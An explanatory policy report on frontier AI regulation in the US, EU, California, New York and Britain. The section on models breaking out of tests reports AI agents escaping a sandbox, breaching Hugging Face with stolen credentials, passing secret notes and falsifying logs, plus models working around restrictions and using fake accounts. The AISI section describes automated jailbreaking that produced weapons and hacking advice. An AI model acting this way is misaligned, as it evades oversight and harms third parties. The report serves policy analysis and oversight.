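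Counting operations is useful mainly because a company can do it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. A threshold based on operations also exempts small companies, which can't afford training on that scale. Computing power is therefore a sensible basis for deciding who must report, as Anderljung and colleagues had suggested, though it is a poor measure of a model's safety. The order used it only to decide who must report, and told the Commerce Department to update the thresholds regularly. Legislators in the European Union, California and New York later adopted their own compute thresholds.

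### Whether secrets would leak

A collection of reports on training plans, cluster locations and the protection of model weights would be valuable to foreign spies and competitors. The Commerce Department called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it, but proposed that companies email their quarterly notices. The Act forbids officials to publish such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence, but this ban does not protect the information from hackers.

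No leak of the reports is publicly known. This is only modest reassurance, because the reporting lasted about a year and a spy who stole the reports would have kept the theft secret. Confidentiality also prevented outsiders from judging whether the government had learned anything useful from the reports. The September 2024 proposal omitted even the number of companies that had answered the survey.

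### Why the duty did not last

The reporting duty ended because it depended on one president's instruction, which the next president could withdraw with a signature. The Defense Production Act still gave the government the power to demand information, and the new administration could have continued the surveys under it. A finished rule might have lasted longer, since an agency normally has to propose a repeal and invite comments first. A statute would have been harder still to remove, because only Congress could have repealed it.

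Like the White House pledges, the government's voluntary testing agreements outlasted the order. The AI Safety Institute signed agreements with two leading developers in 2024, and a national security memorandum that October put it at the centre of the government's model testing. The institute survived under its new name, and more developers signed agreements in 2026. Developers could refuse to take part, but the new administration had less reason to object to an arrangement that companies had accepted.

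Most of the Defense Production Act, the law behind the order, expires unless Congress renews it, including the power to demand information (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). In September 2026 Phillips reported that these provisions were due to expire in December. A bill that a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April would extend them to 2031 but limit the use of Title I to declared emergencies and disasters.

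## The laws in force in the European Union, California and New York

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws imposing duties like those in President Biden's order. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). None of the three laws requires developers to get official approval before releasing a model.

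| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Models above 10²⁶ training operations | Same as California |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Every company that offers such a model in the EU | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Same as California |
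| What they publish | A summary of the training data; signatories of the Code of Practice also publish safety summaries where these help to manage risk | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Same as California, with the framework "in detail" |
| What they test | The model's systemic risks, including by adversarial testing | Whatever their own framework requires | Same as California |
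| Deadline for incident reports | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergencies |
| Who enforces | The European Commission, through its AI Office | The state Attorney General | The state Attorney General and the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
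| Start date | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

### Europe's binding duty and voluntary code

Much of the AI Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, and its strictest duties apply to those capable enough to cause serious harm across the European market. The European Commission, the EU's executive, presumes that a model poses this "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. It can also designate models below the EU threshold, and a developer can argue that a model above it is an exception.

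A developer that knows it is building such a model must notify the Commission. It must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (red-teaming). It must also reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies much of that detail. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with companies, academics and campaign groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety chapter requires signatories to write a safety framework, decide in advance which levels of risk are acceptable, and send the AI Office a report on each model around the time of its release. They must examine at least the risks of weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation of people. Outside evaluators must also test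 the model, unless it is no riskier than one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

A developer that refuses to sign the Code must still meet the duties in the Act. If it signs, it can demonstrate compliance by following the Code, and the AI Office mainly checks whether it has done so. If it doesn't sign, it must persuade the AI Office that its own methods are adequate, and it can expect more questions. Companies therefore have a reason to sign the Code that they didn't have for the Seoul pledges. Because the technical details are in the Code, experts can also revise them without asking the European Parliament to amend the Act.

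Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI all signed the Code in 2025. Mistral had not published the framework it pledged in Seoul, so signing the Code committed it a second time to writing one. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the rest, particularly the part on copyright. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The large Chinese developers were also missing from the original list. The European Commission nevertheless says that most of the relevant providers have signed.

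For the first year the Commission could not penalize anyone, and the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. The office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, lists them: the office may demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a company to correct a problem or reduce a risk, and impose fines. Under the Act, the Commission can even restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the market. This power resembles a licensing body's, except that the Commission has to act first and give reasons.

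The fines are large enough to matter to the biggest companies. Above a turnover of €500 million, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover rather than a fixed amount, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The postponement did not affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

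### California's enforceable frameworks

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which would have required developers to undergo annual outside audits and be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that rules aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Wiener then wrote SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later.

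SB 53 builds on the frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must cover. They include the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. The framework must address "catastrophic risk", which is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

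With each new model, the developer publishes a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It also sends the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about these risks. It protects employees who work on serious safety incidents if they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public.

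The biggest change SB 53 makes from the Seoul pledges is that a large developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework. But the developer can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, almost two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and nothing in the law prevented this.

The penalties are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer, although a court could fine a company for several violations. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents and publish basic facts about each model, but the clause on fines applies only to large developers.

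### New York's changes to the Californian model

The RAISE Act copies much of SB 53. Its final version, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed as a bill in January, uses the same definitions of a frontier model, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident. The previous version had maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times those in the final version, according to the law firm MoFo's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

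New York is stricter about deadlines. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, even if it hasn't formally concluded so. A large developer must also describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject in its framework, whereas California requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. In New York, the developer needs the state's agreement to depart from the quarterly schedule for summaries of internal risks, while in California it can choose another reasonable schedule itself.

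New York also gave oversight of frontier models to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office can write further rules, so it could clarify vague duties without a new statute.

### Models that broke out of their tests

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. The best-documented case began with an OpenAI test of how well its models could hack. To measure their full ability, the company had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from launching cyberattacks. It confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages.

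KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models then found an unknown flaw in the package service and moved from machine to machine in OpenAI's research network until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might be storing the answers to their test, and broke into its systems, partly with stolen credentials. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. It detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

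OpenAI later let the research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigate. They found that many copies of the models had worked together as agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps without supervision. About 1,200 agents found a message board where they left one another secret notes, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The agents had also falsified parts of their activity logs.

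The public learned of this and similar incidents over about three months:

- 16 July: Hugging Face announces that an automated attacker has breached its systems.
- By 21 July: OpenAI acknowledges that its models were responsible. A day earlier it had disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.
- 30 July to 9 September: Anthropic discloses four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests.
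- August and September: Meta and Google confirm that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests.
- Late August: METR and Redwood Research publish their findings on OpenAI.
- Early September: Reuters connects OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website.
- 9 October: Anthropic reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies.

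The four break-ins by Anthropic's models had a different cause from those by OpenAI's. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and it found no attempt at concealment.

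The October disclosure covered internal use as well as tests. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that in most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In July one of its smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders, which marked it as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026).

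### Whether the laws required a report

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Three of the four kinds of incident the law recognises involve actual harm: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, a loss of control that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. OpenAI had lost control of its models, but they injured nobody, and there is no sign of damage approaching $1 billion.

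The fourth kind requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Agents that falsify their logs could fit this description. SB 53 excludes deception only in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. It is harder to determine whether the deception demonstrated a greater risk of mass casualties or $1 billion of damage, and lawyers could argue either side.

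California's officials decided that the attack did not have to be reported. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold". He said this before METR and Redwood Research published their findings about the logs. In December, the office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's committee on privacy and consumer protection, still considered it unclear whether any of the year's incidents had been reportable, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026).

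New York's law was not yet in force. Even if it had been, its 72-hour reporting deadline would have applied only if the incident met California's definition of a reportable incident, which New York also uses.

The European reporting duty was probably the broadest. The Code of Practice gives signatories five days to tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, and it counts cyberattacks among these breaches. OpenAI had signed, and an attack that used stolen credentials to enter another company's production systems seems to qualify. But the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI named two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, so the case for a duty is stronger for Sol, if Europeans could already use it. Breaking the duty also carried no penalty in July, because the Commission could impose fines only from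 August.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities. These may have included the AI Office, whose dealings with companies are largely confidential.

Anthropic's incidents were even less likely to trigger a report in California. The four break-ins caused no known injury, and without concealment they do not fit the category for deception. The false police tip may also have been exempt because it involved Haiku, Anthropic's range of small models, and SB 53 encourages but does not require reports about models trained with 10²⁶ operations or fewer. In Europe, the break-ins raise the same issues as OpenAI's attack, but the false tip is hard to describe as a serious incident because police software discarded it as spam.

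### What voluntary disclosure left out

OpenAI spoke publicly fairly soon after making the connection. If it made the connection no earlier than Hugging Face's announcement, it spoke within five days, well inside California's 15-day limit. Anthropic published incidents that no American law clearly required it to reveal.

But the companies chose what outsiders could examine. OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, yet it limited METR and Redwood Research to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and responded. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that what OpenAI knew, and when, remained an open question.

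A company's silence was also weak evidence that nothing had happened. In late July, KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed that models had escaped containment. Meta and Google made similar disclosures within weeks, and the public learned of the German incident from journalists.

A compulsory report would not have solved all of this, because it goes to the government, not the public. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and New York has a similar exemption. California will publish anonymised totals each year from 2027, and New York from 2028. But a regulator with a confidential report could at least have asked OpenAI about the weeks before 26 June.

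### Enforcement so far

Most of the official response to the Hugging Face attack has relied on general powers that have little to do with frontier AI. According to *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026), fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, including notes an agent had left itself about escaping its controls. *California Subpoenas OpenAI Over AI Cybersecurity Risks* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and that the state had issued a subpoena by early October. A subpoena compels a company to hand over information but is not a finding that it broke the law.

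On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's law on unauthorised computer access. The group wants a court order to keep the company and its agents out of other people's systems, as Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". The group could not have sued under SB 53, which only the Attorney General can enforce.

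Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with SB 53. She added that no frontier company had met the threshold for an incident report when the law passed. She did not say that she had found a violation.

New York has started hiring staff and registering developers before its law takes effect. Its new AI oversight office made its first full-time appointment in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The office has since opened registration for large developers, which must register by 1 January 2027. On 17 November the Attorney General, Letitia James, announced a separate unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

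The EU's AI Office has stronger powers but may have too few people to use them. In a study cited by Lawfare, the think tank Pour Demain found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### Cost, and paperwork without safety

Developers complain that the laws cost money and slow research. The clearest public account of the effort involved comes from OpenAI, which reported "substantial engineering work" and "great cost and delays to frontier research" after it tightened security around its tests. But SB 53 does not require any particular level of security, and its requirements are modest for a large company. A developer can put the required information in the technical document it already publishes with a new model, and California's legislature noted that the major developers had adopted safety frameworks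 before the law existed.

In August, OpenAI asked California to go further than SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. It proposed compulsory monitoring of models during training and testing, and stronger cybersecurity rules. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes an executive, Darren Kimura, who pointed out that competitors may be less able to absorb such costs. OpenAI might therefore gain from a rule that also makes its industry safer. The $500 million revenue threshold limits the damage to start-ups, but a developer just above it would face the same duties as a company many times its size.

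If SB 53 costs companies little because they already did most of what it requires, it may also add little safety. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, warns that the reports could become "a mere administrative formality", since companies must file quarterly summaries even when nothing has changed. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, raises a similar concern. It objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

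Supporters of SB 53 see it as a way to collect evidence for later rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that legislators who act too early may entrench bad rules, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions but requires them to disclose enough for officials to check those precautions. Several contributors to the report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the Californian office that receives the incident reports, so they know the subject well, but some have a stake in it. The report concedes that California needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure that officials learn of serious incidents.

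The Hugging Face attack weakens this defence, because a law meant to produce evidence produced no incident report about the year's most important case. The main flaw is the law's definition of an incident. SB 53 counts deaths, injuries and very large losses, but near misses are often more useful to a regulator because they reveal a danger before anyone is hurt. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair reason not to require reports on everything, but it doesn't justify excluding a case in which a model escapes its developer and attacks another company.

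Wiener, who wrote the vetoed SB 1047, believes that it would have covered the attack. Nobody can test that claim, but the bill's compulsory audits would at least have given outsiders a right to inspect OpenAI without its consent. Two members of Congress who had opposed the bill, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing it. Khanna prefers federal regulation.

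California's legislators are now trying to fix the definition of a catastrophic risk. A bill that Bauer-Kahan introduced in December 2026 would lower the threshold from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. It would also let a state agency shut down models in an emergency and require companies to report loss-of-control incidents. Newsom's administration has recommended basic safety standards and a "kill switch", which had been part of the bill he vetoed.

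### Conflicting state rules

The Trump administration's main complaint about state laws is that companies can't follow 50 different sets of rules. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant State ones", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Several proposals in Congress address whether federal law should override state laws.

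So far the states have mostly copied one another. New York rewrote its law to match the definitions and revenue threshold in California's SB 53, and Illinois has also followed SB 53. Where New York's and California's rules differ, a company can usually satisfy both by meeting the stricter one. For example, a developer that reports an incident to each state within 72 hours meets both deadlines. SB 53 also overrides local rules on catastrophic risk, so developers in California don't face different rules in each city.

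Both states can also accept a federal incident reporting system in place of their own, if the federal standard is at least as strict and the state designates it. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes a more immediate remedy, in which states would exchange confidential safety reports over a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

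The complaint could become more serious, because New York's office can add its own rules and California may soon define a reportable incident much more broadly than New York does. A company could still comply by following the stricter rule, but it would need lawyers to track the differences, and the strictest state would in effect set the standard for the whole country. Critics of state regulation object to that outcome even where the rules do not contradict each other. Supporters reply that Congress could solve the problem by passing a national standard.

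## Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain has no law like those in the European Union, California and New York, but it has one of the world's largest government bodies for testing frontier models, the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI is a civilian organisation that recruits from the intelligence agencies and shares findings with them. It can't order a developer to hand over a model, so it needs the developer's consent for every test before release.

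### From taskforce to security institute

The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of development had surprised even the company heads. That year his government set up a taskforce with an initial £100 million. Its chairman was Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and early backer of Anthropic, who sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest.

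National security officials were involved from the start. The taskforce's first advisory board, announced in September 2023, included Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ (Britain's counterpart to the NSA); Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. The board also included AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio.

In November 2023, at the Bletchley Park summit, Sunak announced that the taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute. It had already changed its name once, and a committee chair remarked on the "continual name changes" in evidence published by the UK Parliament. In February 2025 the Labour government replaced "Safety" with "Security". Ministers said the institute would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or free speech. It still did some research on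 social questions, and later that year it published a study that found chatbots could change people's political opinions.

The institute began in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian ministry for research and digital policy. The government abolished that department in 2026 and divided its policy areas among other departments.

AISI says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. Its funding is about $88 million at the exchange rate The New York Times used, nearly nine times the roughly $10 million that CAISI was due to receive in 2026. The institute also has priority access to the government's supercomputers. Staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many gave up far larger pay packages at AI companies.

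### Spies and civilians

Adam Beaumont, the institute's interim director in the first half of 2026, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer. Other employees came from the intelligence agencies, universities and AI companies. The institute works with the security agencies to identify and prepare for threats. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* announced that the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that advises the public on computer security, were working together on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

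Both sides gain from this arrangement. People who have defended or attacked computer networks can judge whether a model's success in a test would matter in a real attack. A civilian body can publish its results and hire people an intelligence agency would turn away. For example, Xander Davies, who heads one of AISI's red teams, is American, and GCHQ employs only British citizens.

Other governments have copied the institute. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count similar bodies in ten other countries and call AISI "highly effective". They cite the dozens of vulnerabilities it found before models were released, and its free testing software, Inspect, which evaluators in the United States and elsewhere now use.

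It is hard to judge how much of this success comes from the intelligence links, because AISI also had more money than its counterparts, an early start and an unusual ability to attract researchers. Its most sensitive work is secret, so outsiders can't tell how often the agencies' knowledge improved a test, or whether the agencies have used the findings for their own hacking. The British case does show that a testing body can draw on intelligence expertise without being part of an intelligence agency.

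The institute has been less forthcoming with Parliament, even though civilian status makes public scrutiny easier. In September 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee complained that AISI had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting and then offered a date when members were away.

### How a test works

A test begins with an agreement that neither the institute nor the developer is legally required to make. The developer then gives the institute access to the model, usually before release, and the institute runs its own experiments. Some agreements cover more than testing. For example, the institute expanded its collaboration with Google DeepMind through a memorandum of understanding on research.

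Some of the institute's experiments measure what a model can do, such as how far it gets in a simulated cyberattack, and others measure how well its safeguards prevent misuse. The New York Times watched four researchers ask a chatbot for help in making anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a list of materials and step-by-step instructions. The team also broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking advice.

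After a test like this, the institute tells the developer what it found, and the developer tries to fix the weakness and reports back. AISI publishes much of its research but shares a lot only with certain government agencies and companies, so the public learns less than the developer does. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a published method for defeating a safeguard would help anyone who wanted the anthrax recipe. For the same reason, The New York Times agreed not to name the chatbot.

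AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. It published its results, including the model's takeover of a simulated company network, six days after Anthropic announced the model, which gave security specialists an early outside measurement. Anthropic had already decided not to release the model to the public, so the test informed others' defences but not that decision.

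By April 2026 the institute had tested over 30 models, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (Narayan, 2026). He had given the same figure six months earlier.

AISI can have access to a model without knowing how the company developed it, and accounts of how much it knows differ. AISI says it has "privileged access" to developers' methods, but The New York Times reported that its researchers do not learn how the leading models are trained. Both could be true if companies explain their general approach and withhold the details.

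The missing details matter when a company and the institute interpret a result differently. In one AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to improved training or to the models detecting that they were being tested, which is hard to settle from behaviour alone.

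### When developers or Washington withhold a model

Doubts about the institute's access to models arose soon after it was founded. In 2024 a committee of MPs said it was "concerned" by suggestions that AISI could not get access to unreleased models, Computer Weekly reported. The committee asked the government to list the models the institute had tested before release and any changes developers had made as a result. It also wanted the next government to name developers that did not submit their models, according to Wired-Gov. Naming them was the only sanction available, because their promises were voluntary.

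Access then improved. According to Westminster Brief, the government told the House of Commons in May 2026 that AISI was one of the few labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models.

This changed four months later, in early September, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations without giving it to AISI. Kelly (2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*) described this as the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

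Two days later, Politico explained why, reporting that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, relays reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. An American official said the aim was to secure US systems before foreign partners received the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". If that was already the policy in April, it did not stop AISI from publishing its results on Mythos Preview within a week, though American agencies may have reviewed that model first.

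The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government".

Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which matches the time between the two newspaper reports. It lasted more than a month if counted from the first reports about Mythos 5.1. Once a model is on sale, AISI can test it as any customer could, but by then it is too late to influence the release.

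In September at least one company with a long record of cooperation held back a model, apparently because its own government wanted it to. The institute's access therefore depends on Washington as well as on developers' willingness to cooperate, which was the earlier worry. An American administration can suspend that access without changing any British rule or breaking any promise made to Britain.

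Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI should rely less on early access to models. They suggest that it help private British firms become trusted evaluators, certified by an accreditation body, and do more research on how to verify what developers claim about their systems. These changes would make the institute useful even when it can't get access to a model, but they would not give the government the early warning it created the institute to provide.

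### The promised bill

Labour won the 2024 election with a manifesto that promised binding regulation of the few companies building the most powerful models. That July, the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, repeated the aim in vaguer terms. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media reports that the bill would make companies' existing voluntary commitments legally binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day.

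The bill has not become law, and ministers gradually stopped describing it as necessary. Narayan was asked in October 2025 about compulsory testing before release. He replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025) that AISI tested models "in voluntary collaboration" with developers. In April 2026 he said that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated where people use them. Under that approach, a medical regulator would oversee AI in hospitals, for example, but nobody would have special authority over the company that built the underlying model.

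The incidents of summer 2026 reopened the question. In October Narayan said that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". It was considering using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as hospitals and utilities, to improve the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. Reports of near misses would fill the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed in California's law. But the government had not settled the details, and the proposal did not include a power to make companies provide a model.

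*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in Britain's oversight of AI, including the lack of any legal power to obtain a model, make developers report incidents or halt a release. The committee praised AISI but pointed out that it "is not a regulator". It added that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will act when the government's assessment of a model is less favourable than the company's own.

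In a letter dated 29 November, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, also warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they said they remained highly uncertain. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that AISI also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods.

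Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and set out four principles, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Humans should stay in control of AI, developers should report incidents rapidly, independent experts, possibly working inside the companies, should check how developers manage risks, and AI should serve the public good. Burnham presented the principles as the start of an international conversation, not as a plan for a British law. Britain would lead that conversation when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

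Within a week the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, had rejected compulsory independent testing. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports his argument that the United States and China dominate frontier development, so Britain could lose access to foreign models if it legislated alone. If Britain made testing a condition of sale, a developer could release its model there late or not at all. British companies would then lack a useful product, and people defending British networks might lack a tool that attackers elsewhere already had.

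The European Union offers some evidence against Reynolds. Its AI Office gained the power to demand access to models in August 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all signed its Code of Practice by then. But Britain is a much smaller market, so companies have less to lose by leaving it. It is also too early to know how companies will respond when the AI Office uses its power.

A British law would not have prevented the White House's request in September either. OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to satisfy two governments, and Britain could have insisted on its own test only by delaying the models' release to its own citizens. But Reynolds's argument applies mainly to testing before release. A duty to report incidents or protect whistleblowers is much less demanding for a foreign company, and New York and California already require one or both of these from the same developers.

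## The dispute over giving model testing to US intelligence agencies

The United States began with an arrangement much like Britain's, in which a civilian institute tested frontier models with help from intelligence specialists. In spring 2026, officials in the Trump administration argued over a plan to give the intelligence agencies much more of the testing.

### Separate tasks for civilian and secret testers

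The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). In August 2024, NIST announced the institute's first agreements, in which Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give the institute access to their major new models before and after release.

In October 2024 Biden issued a national security memorandum that set which parts of the government would test for which dangers (White House, 2024). It made the institute the developers' main point of contact and put it in charge of unclassified tests before release. Agencies that already held secret information would run the tests that relied on it, and companies could decline any of the tests.

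| Body | What it tested for | Type of test |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute | Help with hacking, biological and chemical weapons; models acting on their own; risks to civil rights | Unclassified |
| NSA, through its AI Security Center | Whether a model could speed up attacks on computer systems | Classified |
| Energy Department, mainly through its nuclear security agency | Help with nuclear and radiological weapons | Classified and unclassified |
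| Energy Department, Homeland Security and the institute together | Help with biological and chemical weapons (a plan for future tests) | Classified |

Every agency that tested a model had to send the institute its results within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. If a test showed that a model could seriously harm the public, the institute would normally tell the developer and recommend a remedy. The NSA could therefore run its own hacking tests without taking over the government's dealings with the companies. The memorandum also required officials planning secret model tests on biological and chemical weapons to make sure that nobody mistook the tests for weapons development, a risk that critics later raised as an objection.

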